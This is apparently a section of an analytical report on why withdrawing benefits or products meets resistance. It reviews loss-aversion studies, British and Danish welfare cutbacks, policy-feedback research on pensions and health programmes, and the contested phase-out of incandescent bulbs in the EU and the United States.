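The economic studies are only indirect evidence about withdrawals. A recession harms voters without anyone deciding to take a particular thing from them, and it often affects much of the electorate at once. Voters can usually identify who decided on a withdrawal, but it may affect few people.

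### How long must people have had something?

Students in the laboratory became attached to mugs within minutes, and people may become attached to a public policy merely because it is labelled the status quo. *Loss Aversion and Status Quo Label Bias* (Moshinsky and Bar-Hillel, 2010) found that people favoured a policy more when its description presented it as the status quo. The drought experiment with student water commissioners is consistent with this, since the students had read about the old allocation but never lived under it.

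People may still think someone has a stronger claim to something the longer that person has had it. Charité, Fisman and Kuziemko (2015), in *Reference Points and Redistributive Preferences*, asked Americans recruited online to choose a tax rate for a man with an income of $250,000. In one version, a corporate takeover had doubled his salary, though he did the same job. In another, he had won a lottery that paid him that sum every year. Some participants read that the takeover or lottery win had happened that year, and others that it had happened five years earlier.

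Participants set an average rate of 28.6 per cent for the man with the recent gain and about 1.7 percentage points less for the man who had held it for five years, a difference of about $4,250 a year. These figures cover people who answered the tax question before any other experiment. In the full sample the gap was 1.17 points, and the statistical evidence for it was weak. The lottery version produced a smaller difference in the same direction, which suggests that the gap did not arise only because five years in a well-paid job looked more deserving.

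A related experiment by Charité and colleagues suggests that people can respect a claim to money even when the owner has only just received it. Participants could move money between two strangers, one assigned $5 and the other $15 by a coin toss. They removed 94 per cent of the gap when the strangers didn't know these amounts, but only 77 per cent when the strangers did. The result held even when the strangers had heard in advance that the amounts might change. By the same logic, bystanders might sympathise with customers who lose a product that a company has announced but not yet delivered.

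Both experiments measure respect for other people's gains, so they provide little evidence of how hard people would fight for their own. They also don't establish how long a gain takes to become the reference point. Alesina and Passarelli treat that as an open question and expect the answer to vary by policy. Charité and colleagues cite research by Rafael Di Tella and others in which people's happiness returned to its earlier level about four years after a change in income, but people may get used to a new phone app much faster than to a new salary.

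Voters' age may matter too. Alesina and Passarelli assume that the psychological burden of a change lasts only until people get used to it, so younger voters have longer to enjoy the benefits afterwards. If older voters have one such period ahead of them and younger voters have two, a λ of 2 works like 1.5 for the young. Alesina and Passarelli therefore predict fewer and smaller policy changes in ageing societies, but they don't test this.

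### Cutbacks and expansions in Britain and Denmark

Welfare reforms are a closer parallel to withdrawals than recessions are, because governments decide to take benefits away. *Risky business?* (Lee, Jensen and colleagues, 2020) studied changes to old-age pensions and unemployment protection in Britain from 1946 to 2014 and in Denmark from 1957 to 2014. Most earlier research looked only at cutbacks, even though governments often cut one benefit and expand another in the same year. Researchers who count only the cut may conclude that voters ignored it when an expansion made up for it.

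The team recorded every legal change to 13 features of each programme, such as the level of benefits and how long people could receive them, and classified each as a cutback or an expansion. For example, they counted Britain's 1995 reduction in the maximum duration of unemployment insurance benefits, from a year to six months, as one cutback. They then compared the number of changes in each year with the government's average poll rating in the following year. Their full models control for economic growth, inflation, unemployment and the time since the last election, and, for Denmark, the number of governing parties.

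The table shows the estimated change in government support, in percentage points, after one cutback or one expansion.

| Programme | After a cutback | After an expansion |
|---|---|---|
| British pensions | −1.21 | +0.71 |
| British unemployment protection | −0.58 | +2.29 |
| Danish pensions | −0.39 | +0.89 |
| Danish unemployment protection | −0.09 | −0.62 |

British voters punished cuts to both pensions and unemployment protection, and Danish voters punished cuts to pensions. Voters punished cuts more than they rewarded expansions only in the case of British pensions, and that difference was too uncertain to count as evidence of a bias. British voters clearly rewarded expansions of unemployment protection more than they punished cuts to it, although this estimate is based on few expansions. Lee and colleagues conclude that voters punish cuts about as much as they reward expansions.

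Danish unemployment protection is the exception. Cutbacks had no measurable effect on support for the government, which fell after expansions. Lee and colleagues call the result a puzzle, but suggest that Danes may have seen their benefits as already generous and further spending as wasteful. Since Danish voters didn't reward these expansions, the case that rewards roughly equal punishments rests on the other three comparisons.

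Lee and colleagues don't think their results disprove negativity bias. They suspect that governments hide cuts in technical rules and make expansions easy to notice. For instance, a change to the formula that adjusts pensions for inflation attracts less attention than a cheque in the post. Voters' reactions to cuts and expansions could therefore look equally strong, even if voters would react more strongly to cuts that were as visible as expansions. Governments may also avoid the cuts they expect voters to hate most, which would leave mainly the less unpopular cuts in the data.

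The estimates are also consistent with a moderate bias. The British pension figures imply a punishment about 1.7 times the reward, which is within the range of published estimates of λ. The full British models used only 53 years of data, too few to reliably distinguish that ratio from equality. Lee and colleagues also calculated their margins of error by grouping the years by type of government, which gave two groups in Britain and three in Denmark. This method tends to understate uncertainty with so few groups, so even the apparently firm results may be less certain than reported.

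The study compares taking a benefit away with granting a new one, not with an advance limit, which prevents people from getting something new. The nearest equivalent to an advance limit would be a government that considers a more generous pension and then decides against it. Lee and colleagues recorded only laws that passed, so such a decision would appear in their data as no change. If voters hardly notice such decisions, withdrawals could still be riskier than advance limits, even though voters punish losses and reward gains equally.

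### Why anger may not become a vote

Experiments on wording also suggest that people can feel strongly about something without changing their view of what the government should do. Sahn, Stoker and Lerman surveyed 3,510 American adults in January 2020 for *Equivalency Framing of Problems and Policy Solutions*, asking about four problems, including access to hospitals and contaminated fish. Some participants read that 80 per cent of Americans lived close enough to a hospital for adequate emergency care, and others read the equivalent statement that 20 per cent lived too far away.

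On a seven-point scale, the negative wording raised anger by 0.67 points and worry by 0.47. It also led people to judge the problems as more serious. It had a smaller effect, 0.28 points, on how much priority people wanted the government to give the problems. When Sahn and colleagues analysed the four problems separately, this last effect was clear for only one.

Other participants read about a problem together with a policy to reduce it. For the hospital policy, some read that it would raise the share of people living close enough from 80 to 90 per cent, and others that it would lower the share living too far away from 20 to 10 per cent. The wording made no reliable difference to approval or to willingness to support a petition or volunteer.

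None of these policies took anything away, so the experiment can't show how people would react to a withdrawal. Wording can also affect policy choices in other settings. Sahn and colleagues describe an experiment by George Quattrone and Amos Tversky in which people chose between two economic policies. When people were given unemployment rates of 10 and 5 per cent, 64 per cent chose the policy with less unemployment, but only 46 per cent chose it when they were given the equivalent employment rates of 90 and 95 per cent.

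The strength of people's feelings about a loss is therefore not enough to predict their votes, because voters first have to notice the loss and connect it with a government decision. Lee and colleagues cite a study by Klaus Armingeon and Nathalie Giger, which found that welfare cuts hurt governments only when the cuts became a campaign issue.

Timing can weaken the reaction further. Voters may be angry when parliament passes a cut but care more about an improving economy by the time they vote. Pension changes often take effect years or decades later, when another government may be in office. Other government actions may also offset the loss. In the British data, a pension cut combined with one pension expansion had no statistically reliable effect on support.

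A government would find it harder to hide the loss of a technology. Most pensioners won't notice a small change to an inflation formula, but users notice immediately when an app stops opening, and they may know exactly who ordered the withdrawal. However, only some voters use any one product, and those who do will have other reasons for choosing a party. A withdrawal could therefore bring thousands of complaints within a week without changing the government's poll rating.

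## How do existing programmes create their own defenders?

Governments abandon some cuts because too many people are ready to fight them, and these cuts can't show up in poll ratings. Pierson argues that social programmes create much of this resistance themselves. When governments set up the big pension and health programmes, few organisations had a stake in them. He quotes an estimate that by the late 1980s, almost half the electorate in many countries received a benefit or a wage from the welfare state.

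### How recipients become a constituency

Social Security, the American public pension, is the standard example. It gives older people an income and lets them retire, so they have money for political donations and time for campaigns. It also gives them a reason to follow politics, because Congress can change their benefits. Campbell (2012), in *Policy Makes Mass Politics*, reports that older Americans get over half their income from the programme on average, and the poorest two-fifths get nearly all of theirs from it. Pierson calls these effects on political participation *resource effects*.

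People also come to see the pension as theirs by right. Workers pay for it through a payroll tax, so they feel they have earned it. Officials then contact them to start the payments and help them claim the full amount. Pierson uses the term *interpretive effects* for what people learn from such experiences about their standing with the government.

The programme also gives organisations a benefit to protect and members to recruit. By the late 1980s AARP, the largest American association of retired people, had 28 million members and a staff of 1,300, more than 100 of whom worked on legislation. An organisation of that size can study a bill and warn its members about changes few would have noticed.

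Some programmes are hard to end even without such pressure. Workers' Social Security taxes pay for current pensions, so if Congress replaced the programme with individual savings accounts, workers would have to save for their own retirement while still supporting people who had already retired. Someone who now pays 10 per cent of their wages might have to pay 20 per cent, half for current pensioners and half into their own account. Campbell credits Pierson's 1994 book, *Dismantling the Welfare State?*, with explaining how this "double payment" problem blocks privatisation.

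### Why politicians fear the blame

Suppose a government takes 1,000 euros a year from each of a million recipients and shares the money among 50 million taxpayers. Each taxpayer gains 20 euros a year. The total gain equals the total loss, but a recipient has far more reason than a taxpayer to write to a politician or join a protest. The taxpayers may not notice their 20 euros, or may doubt they will get them. This imbalance would exist even if everyone weighed losses and gains equally, and loss aversion would make it worse.

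Pierson took the idea of blame avoidance from the political scientist Kent Weaver, who introduced it in 1986 as a contrast to *credit claiming*, in which politicians seek votes for benefits they have delivered (Jensen, Wenzelburger and Zohlnhöfer, 2019, *Dismantling the Welfare State? after Twenty-five years*). A politician who mainly wants to avoid blame may reject a cut that would benefit the country as a whole, because only those who lose from it will remember it.

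Pierson thinks a government with few checks on its power has a smaller advantage in cutting programmes than one might expect. In a centralised system, voters know the government could have prevented a cut, so they know whom to blame. Where several parties or levels of government have to agree, a cut is harder to pass, but they can share the blame. In 1989, for example, every German party except the Greens backed a reform that trimmed pensions and raised contributions.

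### What Thatcher and Reagan could and could not cut

Margaret Thatcher in Britain and Ronald Reagan in the United States both took office wanting a smaller welfare state. Thatcher had firm control of Parliament, while Reagan had to bargain with Congress and the states. If existing programmes had no defenders, Thatcher at least should have been able to cut almost anything. The table shows the main attempts that Pierson describes.

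| Programme | What the government wanted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| British council housing | To sell homes to tenants and reduce subsidies | Tenants bought about 1.5 million homes, and subsidies for those who stayed fell sharply |
| SERPS, Britain's earnings-related state pension | To abolish it | Abolition failed, but large reductions passed |
| British National Health Service (NHS) | To explore privatisation | The government retreated after a public outcry |
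| AFDC, American cash aid for poor families | To reduce spending | Significant cuts, many of them made by the states |
| AFDC and food stamps | To hand responsibility to the states | Nobody in Congress would sponsor the plan |
| US Social Security | To repair its finances | A commission from both parties agreed moderate reforms |

By the end of the 1980s the Thatcher government was promising that "the NHS is safe with us". According to figures Pierson gives, government spending on housing, education, health and benefits was 26.1 per cent of trend national income in 1979 and 25.6 per cent in 1990. He warns against relying on such totals, because high unemployment can keep spending up while individual entitlements shrink, and some pension cuts take decades to show up in spending.

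The cuts that succeeded used three strategies, which Jensen and colleagues take from the 1994 book:

- *Obfuscation* makes a cut hard to see or hard to trace to the people responsible.
- *Division* targets some recipients and spares others, so that they don't resist together.
- *Compensation* gives something to people who would otherwise fight the cut.

Inflation can hide cuts to a programme. AFDC payments did not rise automatically with prices, so states could cut their real value by not raising them. A payment fixed at 100 dollars buys about 17 per cent less after two years of 10 per cent inflation. Pierson notes that the real value of AFDC fell more under Jimmy Carter, when inflation was high, than under his successor, Reagan. The British government similarly saved money on the basic pension by changing the formula for annual increases.

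Council house sales both compensated tenants and divided them. Tenants who bought their homes gained an asset, which left the remaining tenants with fewer allies against the loss of subsidies. When the government cut SERPS, the state earnings-related pension scheme, it offered tax incentives for private pensions to make the cut less painful, but the incentives used up part of the savings. Jensen and colleagues say that Thatcher succeeded in cutting SERPS because the programme had not yet matured. That fits the idea that defenders accumulate over time, although a single pension scheme is weak evidence.

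Later readers have often remembered only the failures. Jensen and colleagues point out that the 1994 book also found extensive cuts to housing and unemployment insurance in both countries. Other researchers, including Walter Korpi and Joakim Palme, later found that benefits in many countries had become much less generous. The evidence therefore indicates which programmes are difficult to cut, but not that governments can't cut the welfare state.

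The account can also become circular, because one can credit the programme's defenders when a cut fails and a clever strategy when it passes. A fair test would rate the defenders' strength before anyone knew the outcome. AFDC's recipients were poor, relatively few and politically inactive, so the account would have passed this test when Congress replaced the programme in 1996 with one that had lifetime limits and work requirements. But according to Campbell, the public supported those changes, so blame avoidance can't fully explain them. A cut can win votes if most people think the recipients don't deserve the benefit.

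### Do benefits make people more active?

Campbell's research, published in 2003, found that as Social Security grew, older Americans went from being the least politically active age group to the most active. The effect was strongest among those with low incomes, for whom the pension mattered most. Richer people usually take more part in politics, so greater wealth or free time alone would not easily explain why the poorest older people responded most. When the government proposed cuts in the 1980s and 1990s to Social Security and Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, they were the only age group to send far more letters to elected officials.

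The GI Bill of 1944 paid for American veterans' education. Suzanne Mettler's 2005 study found that veterans who used this benefit later took more part in politics and community organisations. Education probably gave them useful skills, but Mettler also found that they felt an obligation to a country that had treated them well. This supports Pierson less strongly than the pension study does, because the veterans had already finished their education, so most of their activity can't have been meant to protect a benefit they were still receiving.

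In both studies, veterans who pursued an education may have been more ambitious than those who didn't, and ambitious people might have become active anyway. Campbell lists ambition among the differences that researchers often can't measure. People's memories are also imperfect, which matters when researchers ask them about benefits they received decades ago.

Oregon provided a better test in 2008, when it allocated places in Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, almost at random. People who won places should therefore have been similar in other respects to those who did not. The economists Katherine Baicker and Amy Finkelstein found that the chance of coverage raised turnout in that year's presidential election by about 7 per cent, but the effect soon faded.

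Larsen (2019), in *Policy Feedback Effects on Mass Publics*, gathered 578 estimates from 65 published studies to see how often policies affect what citizens think or do. He could calculate the ratio of the estimate to its standard error for 451 of them, and the median ratio was 1.62. A result usually counts as statistically significant when this ratio is at least 1.96, so most of these estimates were not significant.

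The effects also tended to be small. The 94 that Larsen could put on a common scale averaged 0.13. This means that when exposure to a policy differed by one standard deviation (a measure of how much people typically vary), the outcome differed by about an eighth of a standard deviation. The largest effect was 0.73. In the simplest comparison, effects averaged about 0.17 for political participation and 0.07 for general attitudes such as trust in government, with effects on people's views of particular policies in between.

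These results fit Campbell's view that benefits change behaviour more reliably than they change opinion. They don't fit another part of the theory, because Larsen found no evidence that personal experience of a policy had a larger effect than merely living under it. But few of the studies followed the same people as their benefits changed, so they may have missed such a difference. Larsen also left out unpublished work, so the true average effect may be lower.

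A small average effect on citizens doesn't rule out strong resistance to a particular cut. If a cut affects a million people and 1 per cent of them write to their representatives, that makes 10,000 letters. An organisation can also lobby effectively while most of its members do nothing. Larsen's review covers only the public, so it doesn't show how much organised groups protect programmes.

### When a programme weakens its own support

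Some programmes make their recipients less likely to fight cuts. AFDC paid too little to leave people spare money or time for politics. Caseworkers also had wide power over who received it, and Joe Soss found that recipients came to see the whole government as arbitrary. They took part in politics even less than their low incomes would predict. Cutting such a programme causes serious losses, but the people who suffer them are unlikely to protest much.

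Voters also tend to want less spending after it rises and more after it falls, so Christopher Wlezien (1995) compared them to a thermostat. This is compatible with Pierson's claim, because a programme can change how much spending voters want. Suppose a voter wants a health budget of 100. As Wlezien would predict, the voter asks for more at 80 and less at 120. If years of using the service raise the voter's preferred budget to 120, which is the kind of change Pierson describes, the voter will then defend a budget of 120 and still object to 140.

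The thermostatic model of public opinion makes one of Pierson's observations ambiguous. Support for social spending rose in both Britain and the United States once cuts began or seemed likely. He takes this as a sign of deep attachment to the welfare state, but voters may have wanted a modest cut and thought they had now got it. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would need to ask people how much total spending they want, not only whether they want more or less than now.

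A policy can lose supporters as its side effects become clearer. Grace Skogstad's study of European support for biofuels, such as fuel made from crops, describes an early coalition of farmers, manufacturers and environmental groups. As evidence grew that the policy affected land use and food prices, some of them turned against it. The EU reduced its support but didn't abolish it, because other members of the coalition still had a stake in it.

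In the late 1980s Congress created a new benefit for older people and soon repealed it after they lobbied against it. The Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act limited what they had to pay towards their own treatment. To fund it, Congress raised premiums for all Medicare recipients and put an extra income tax on the richest 40 per cent. Few recipients ever had bills large enough to reach the limit, and many of those who would pay the most already had private insurance against such costs.

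This is consistent with the claim that benefits create defenders, because for many older people the act was mostly a new cost, and it threatened to make them pay for protection they already had. Campbell contrasts the act with the prescription drug benefit that Congress added to Medicare in 2003, which did acquire defenders. More than 80 per cent of older people took at least one prescription medicine, general taxes covered most of the cost, and the coverage applied from the first dollar. A law that creates a benefit may therefore do little to change the politics if few people use the benefit or can see who provides it.

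### The Affordable Care Act

The Affordable Care Act survived the repeal attempts of 2017, but it had taken years to win majority support. This was despite Congress scheduling popular provisions to take effect early and delaying unpopular ones, such as a charge on people without insurance.

One of the law's main provisions expanded Medicaid, but only some states took part, which lets researchers compare them. Michael Sances and Joshua Clinton found that people in the expansion states approved of the law more, but only after the 2016 election had made repeal a realistic prospect. People who gained insurance may have taken it for granted until they risked losing it. If so, a survey about a product that nobody is threatening to withdraw could underestimate how much its users would resist losing it.

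Jake Haselswerdt linked the expansion to higher turnout among both Democrats who liked the law and Republicans who opposed it. Charles Courtemanche and colleagues found no reliable effect on turnout when they looked at all the law's provisions for extending insurance together. Individual voters may have mattered less to the expansion's survival than state governments, which would have had to deal with the loss of federal money if it ended.

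Another popular provision let people under 26 stay on their parents' insurance. Many families used it, yet Jacqueline Chattopadhyay found that it didn't raise young people's turnout. Their parents paid for the coverage and private insurers provided it, so the government's role may have been hard to see.

In 2021 Congress temporarily increased the law's subsidies for private insurance, and it later extended the increase to the end of 2025. The increase then expired, even though millions of people received the subsidies and insurers also gained from them. Defenders had a harder task than in 2017 because they needed a majority in Congress to keep the larger subsidies, whereas in 2017 opponents had needed one to repeal the whole law.

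An expiry date therefore changes who has to act, even if it doesn't change how recipients feel. It also makes it harder to tell who is responsible, because nobody has to vote for a cut. But recipients still see their premiums rise, and an opposition party has a strong incentive to tell them why.

### Do products create defenders too?

A privately supplied technology can acquire defenders in much the same way as a pension. When thousands of delivery firms use a navigation service, for example, their drivers save time, and the firms plan routes and hire staff on the assumption that the service will continue. Software companies may build products on top of it. A government ban would impose large, immediate losses on all these groups, while its benefits might be spread thinly over everyone else.

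The supplier would start with lawyers, money and a way to alert every user as soon as someone proposes a rule. An association of pensioners needs decades to build these advantages.

American health insurance shows that a private arrangement can have lasting political effects. Employers began to offer insurance widely during the Second World War, and Congress later subsidised it through the tax system. Campbell describes Jacob Hacker's finding that this gave employers, insurers and other groups a stake in the existing system, and that they blocked wider reform for many years. Employer insurance is only a limited comparison for an ordinary product, because the tax subsidy made it partly a public programme.

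Most products don't give their users the kind of legal claim that a public pension does. Workers who have paid payroll tax for 30 years believe the government owes them benefits, and the law defines those benefits. People who use a free app may feel entitled to keep using it, but they usually have no comparable claim, so a court or legislator has less reason to agree with them.

Users of a product also have less in common than pensioners do. A pension formula treats people in similar positions alike, but one person may depend on a piece of software for a living while another opens it twice a year. Campbell says that programmes produce more activism when recipients can identify one another and expect to benefit for life. Many products meet neither condition, because their users are often strangers who expect to replace the product within a few years.

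Resistance also depends on whether users have alternatives. A driver who loses one navigation service may be able to switch to another in an afternoon, while a pensioner can't move to another country's Social Security. Some users will switch instead of protesting, and the rival service may welcome the withdrawal. This would make products easier to withdraw than pensions, except where one supplier dominates or a ban covers every version.

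Users also cannot always rely on the supplier to help them resist a withdrawal. Both want to keep the product when a regulator orders its withdrawal, but if the company itself decides to retire it, users face the organisation with the most money and information, and they may have no group of their own. Public programmes have a similar split when officials want cuts, but pensioners can still appeal to politicians and vote. A company's customers can complain or take their money elsewhere, as AI users have done.

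These differences suggest that resistance should be strongest when many businesses depend on a product, no close substitute exists and the supplier opposes the withdrawal. Withdrawing a popular product with none of these features may still provoke complaints, but its users will find it harder to turn them into political pressure. This is an inference from public programmes, since the studies that Campbell and Larsen review mostly concern what governments provide or regulate.

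A restriction can also gain defenders once it is in force. Studies in France, Germany and the Netherlands found that people became more supportive of smoking bans after governments adopted them. By then, non-smokers had experienced the cleaner air and bars had adapted. A government that wants to withdraw a product may therefore meet the most resistance before the rule takes effect, when users know what they will lose and hardly anyone has experienced the benefits.

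## Why was the phase-out of incandescent bulbs contested?

The European Union began to phase out incandescent light bulbs on 1 September 2009, and German shoppers stocked up on them for months beforehand. The United States passed a similar law in 2007, and politicians there were still fighting over bulbs in 2026. People may resist a phase-out because they are reluctant to lose a familiar product, because they dislike its replacements, or because of party conflict, and comparing the two cases helps to separate these causes.

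### How the European rule worked

An incandescent bulb makes light by heating a thin wire, and turns only about 5 per cent of its electricity into light. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 244/2009* (2009) didn't ban it by name. It limited the power a household lamp could use for a given amount of light, measured in lumens. If Φ is the light output, the limits in watts were

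- 0.8 × (0.88√Φ + 0.049Φ) for clear lamps
- 0.24√Φ + 0.0103Φ for frosted lamps.

A 950-lumen lamp could therefore use at most about 59 watts if it was clear and 17 if it was frosted. An incandescent bulb of that brightness uses about 80. The better halogen bulbs, which also heat a wire but use about a quarter less power, could meet the limit for clear lamps. At the time, only compact fluorescent lamps (CFLs) could in practice meet the limit for frosted ones.

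The EU phased out clear bulbs in stages, starting with the brightest. Until the stricter limit applied to them, dimmer clear bulbs had to meet only a looser one, about 81 watts for a bulb producing 950 lumens, which an ordinary bulb could just meet. The table follows the timetable in the European Commission's *Full Impact Assessment* (2009).

| From 1 September | What changed |
|---|---|
| 2009 | End of clear incandescent bulbs of 100 watts and above, and of all frosted ones |
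| 2010 | End of 75-watt bulbs |
| 2011 | End of 60-watt bulbs |
| 2012 | End of bulbs of 40 watts and below |
| 2013 | Stricter quality requirements for the remaining lamps |
| 2016 (planned) | End of most of the remaining halogen bulbs |

The limits applied only to lamps that companies newly placed on the market. The Christian Science Monitor's *Light bulb ban finds some Europeans in the dark* (2009) reported that shops could sell their old stock until it ran out. People could also keep using the bulbs they had at home.

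The European Commission also gave up much of the possible energy savings to keep clear halogen bulbs, a close substitute for incandescents, on sale. Allowing only CFLs would have saved 86 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2020, about as much as Finland used in a year. The Commission's preferred version would save 39 terawatt-hours. The Commission kept halogens for people who wanted a bright point of light or had old dimmers, and for some 250,000 Europeans with light-sensitive conditions that bare CFLs might aggravate.

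Halogens mattered to manufacturers too, because factories could convert incandescent production lines to make them. The lamp industry had warned that a fast phase-out could eliminate 10,000 jobs. The Commission expected at most 2,000 to 3,000 job losses, and thought manufacturers' turnover would rise because the replacements cost more. Users who wanted to keep the old bulb therefore couldn't count on its makers for support, which matters if resistance is strongest where the supplier opposes a withdrawal.

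### Who stockpiled

Officials expected people to stock up on bulbs, but sales clearly rose in only some countries. In the first quarter of 2009, bulb sales rose by 17 per cent from the year before in Germany but fell by 8.6 per cent in France, 22.5 per cent in Britain and 34.5 per cent in the Netherlands, according to figures from the market research firm GfK in the German Federal Environment Agency's *Hoarding light bulbs is nonsense* (2009).

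German buying then accelerated. Sales rose by about 35 per cent over the first half of 2009, according to GfK figures in China Daily's *Hoarding energy-guzzling bulbs ahead of EU ban* (2009). If first- and second-quarter sales were about equal in 2008, second-quarter sales must have risen by roughly 53 per cent. Some German retailers reported a 600 per cent jump in sales of 100-watt bulbs after the end of July.

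Sales of incandescent bulbs fell in Europe as a whole. IEA 4E's *Mapping Document* (2011), from an International Energy Agency research programme, puts sales in the EU, Switzerland and Norway at 1,649 million in 2008, 1,319 million in 2009 and 1,108 million in 2010, though it describes the figures from 2008 onwards as less reliable. Annual totals can also hide a rush to buy bulbs in the weeks before a deadline.

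Britons bought 19 million 100-watt incandescent bulbs in the year to mid-2008 and 8.7 million in the following year, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Deutschland Devours the Last of Its 100-Watt Incandescent Bulbs* (2010). Falling sales don't prove that people were content with the phase-out. Some British and French retailers were already removing incandescent bulbs voluntarily, so customers may have bought fewer because fewer were on the shelves.

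The same article describes a couple near Frankfurt who stored 3,000 bulbs in their attic, which they calculated would last them for life. A British woman bought 1,000 for about $750, and the *Daily Mail* gave away 25,000 in protest at European interference. But stockpiling isn't necessarily protest, and people who have stored enough bulbs have less reason to campaign against the rule because they have avoided the loss, at least for some years.

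### What people disliked about the replacements

Many complaints concerned real faults in CFLs. In *Germans hoard incandescent bulbs* (Nickisch, 2009), a saleswoman in a Berlin hardware store said customers found the new light harsher. Others complained that the lamps brightened slowly and broke easily. The Federal Environment Agency blamed the hoarding on "old prejudices" and advised people to buy better lamps. Yet the disadvantages of CFLs listed in the Commission's own assessment included mediocre colour, slow warm-up, poor compatibility with dimmers and a bad fit in many light fittings.

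Price was a weaker complaint for most uses. An incandescent bulb cost about 60 cents and a CFL about €4.63, but a CFL can use as little as 12 watts to replace a 60-watt incandescent. At the Commission's electricity price of 13.6 cents per kilowatt-hour, a CFL used for three hours a day would save about €7 a year and repay the extra €4.03 within seven months. In a cupboard lit for ten hours a year, it would save 6.5 cents a year and take about 60 years to repay the difference. The rule covered both cases because it applied to lamps wherever people installed them.

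Mercury was a real hazard if a CFL broke. The Commission argued that the phase-out would still reduce total mercury emissions, because power stations also emit mercury and would have to generate less electricity. This answers the environmental objection, but not parents' worry about mercury exposure from a lamp broken at home.

The German lighting designer Ingo Maurer, who hated the colour of CFLs, proposed a levy on inefficient lamps instead of a ban. A levy would let people keep incandescent bulbs where they valued them most. *Empirically grounded agent-based policy evaluation of the adoption of sustainable lighting* (2022) compared the two approaches in a simulation of consumers. With a gradual price rise, about 75 per cent of lamps were non-incandescent by 2025. With a ban, the share quickly reached 100 per cent, but the simulated consumers remained dissatisfied with the remaining options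 long afterwards. The result depends on how the model represents satisfaction, so it illustrates the trade-off but doesn't measure what real households felt.

Sales fit the view that many people objected more to CFLs than to change. Across Europe, CFL sales rose by 30 per cent between September and December 2009, but in Germany they had fallen 5 per cent by Christmas. By 2013, halogen sales in seven large European countries were well above forecasts. Customers who could no longer buy the old bulb often chose halogens, the replacement most like it, even though they saved less money that way.

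### What changed when LEDs improved

Light-emitting diodes (LEDs) removed much of the practical case against the phase-out. In 2010 a decent LED lamp was expensive. By 2014, half of a sample of 19 lamps sold at or below the prices forecast for 2020 to 2025, according to the Danish Energy Agency and CLASP's *European LED Market Evolution and Policy Impacts* (2015). A buyer who replaced a halogen bulb used for three hours a day would recover the LED's price in less than a year. In January 2015, Danish shops sold a 400-lumen LED lamp for €2.90, at most half the price of a year earlier.

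Quality had improved too. In Danish and Swedish tests, some LED lamps matched the shape, size and light of the incandescent bulbs they replaced. All five dimmable models worked with at least one of the two common types of dimmer, but only two worked with both. The furniture chain IKEA announced that it would sell only LED lamps from 2016.

The Danish agency and CLASP, a group that promotes efficient appliances, were arguing against a Commission proposal to delay the 2016 step by two years, so they had a reason to emphasise good news. Even so, the dispute shows that the disagreement was now about when to phase out halogens, and neither side was proposing to bring back the old bulb.

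### The American fight

The American law initially had bipartisan support. The Energy Independence and Security Act, which President George W. Bush signed in 2007, required manufacturers to make household bulbs about 25 per cent more efficient but still allowed incandescent technology, as Inside Lighting's *DOE Seeks New Path for Future Light Bulb Standards* (2026) explains. It also required the Department of Energy (DOE) to consider a later minimum of 45 lumens per watt. Ordinary incandescent bulbs produce about 13 lumens per watt and mains-voltage halogens about 16, so the later standard would remove both from the market.

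Republicans turned against the law before its first limits took effect in 2012. A repeal bill failed in the House of Representatives in 2011, and Congress then barred the Department of Energy from spending money to enforce the first standards. The radio host Rush Limbaugh objected on grounds of liberty: "Let there be incandescent light and freedom", as quoted in Green Building Advisor's *Energy Department Reverses Light Bulb Standards*.

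The Obama administration extended the rules to more types of bulb, but in 2019 the Trump administration stopped them from taking effect. Fifteen states and several campaign groups sued, according to NRDC's *Trump Administration Defies 2007 Law & Ties Americans to Energy-Wasting Bulbs*, while the manufacturers' trade association welcomed the reversal. In 2022 the Biden administration restored the wider definition and adopted the minimum of 45 lumens per watt, and from August 2023 retailers could no longer sell general-purpose bulbs below it. In 2024 the department adopted a stricter standard of 120 lumens per watt for bulbs made from July 2028.

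Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, and his first executive order listed light bulbs among the products Americans should be free to choose. The practical effects have been small:

- In February 2025 the department said it was postponing the standards for bulbs. The legal notice, the US Department of Energy's *Energy Conservation Program* (2025), delayed only changes to a test procedure.
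- Senator Mike Lee introduced a bill in 2025 to remove bulbs from the department's efficiency programme and repeal three Biden-era rules. The Senate referred it to the committee he chairs, and in April 2026 Gantert (2026), in *Trump Sought to Reverse Ban on Incandescent Light Bulbs*, reported that traditional bulbs had not returned to ordinary shops.
- In July 2026 the department proposed new procedures that would make stricter standards harder to justify in future. The proposal doesn't repeal any existing bulb standard.

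One reason for the slow progress is that federal law generally prevents the department from weakening a standard once it is in force, as The Spokesman-Review's *Trump administration moves to gut energy efficiency rules for home appliances* reports. Appliance makers also objected to wider rollbacks proposed in 2025, because they had already invested in efficient products and feared losing ground to competitors who hadn't. Manufacturers can therefore come to defend an efficiency rule, although bulb makers supported the 2019 reversal.

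### Loss, bad substitutes or party conflict?

GfK's early figures show that sales of incandescent bulbs rose in Germany but fell in three neighbouring markets, even though every EU member state faced the same rule on the same date. This suggests that attachment to the old product was not enough to cause stockpiling. Voluntary removals by retailers may explain part of the difference in Britain and France. The poor quality of substitutes can't explain the rest on its own, since CFLs were no worse in Germany than in the Netherlands. Germans may have cared more about the colour of the light, or press coverage of hoarding may have encouraged more of it, but the sales figures don't show which.

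The quality of the substitutes explains what people complained about and why so many chose halogens. It also explains why a rule that seemed intrusive in 2009 was easier to live with once a good LED lamp cost a few euros. It explains much less about American politics after 2023. By then LEDs were cheap and common, yet Lee argued that the bulb regulations were "about controlling people". Better lamps don't answer that objection, because it is about who decides.

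Some of the remaining opposition has practical grounds. Ben Lieberman of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which campaigns against regulation, told Gantert that incandescent bulbs still make sense in rarely used fittings, as the cupboard calculation suggests. He also argued that LEDs would have gained customers without a ban, as word processors did when they replaced typewriters. If he is right, both the rule's benefits and the loss it imposes shrink as LEDs improve. Other critics still prefer incandescent light or worry about flicker and blue light.

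Party conflict therefore best explains why the American dispute lasted, though not why people disliked CFLs. The evidence for this comes mainly from politicians and commentators. It shows that bulbs became a symbol of government control for prominent Republicans, but not how many Republican voters minded buying an LED.

Political institutions probably mattered as well. In the EU, the Commission needed a qualified majority in a committee of member states and had to let Parliament and national governments scrutinise the rule. It adopted the regulation in March 2009 and ended sales of new 40-watt bulbs by September 2012. In the United States, nearly 16 years passed between the 2007 act and the 2023 sales ban, and each change of president gave opponents another chance. British newspapers were just as angry, but they blamed the EU, which their readers couldn't vote out at a general election.

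### A mild withdrawal

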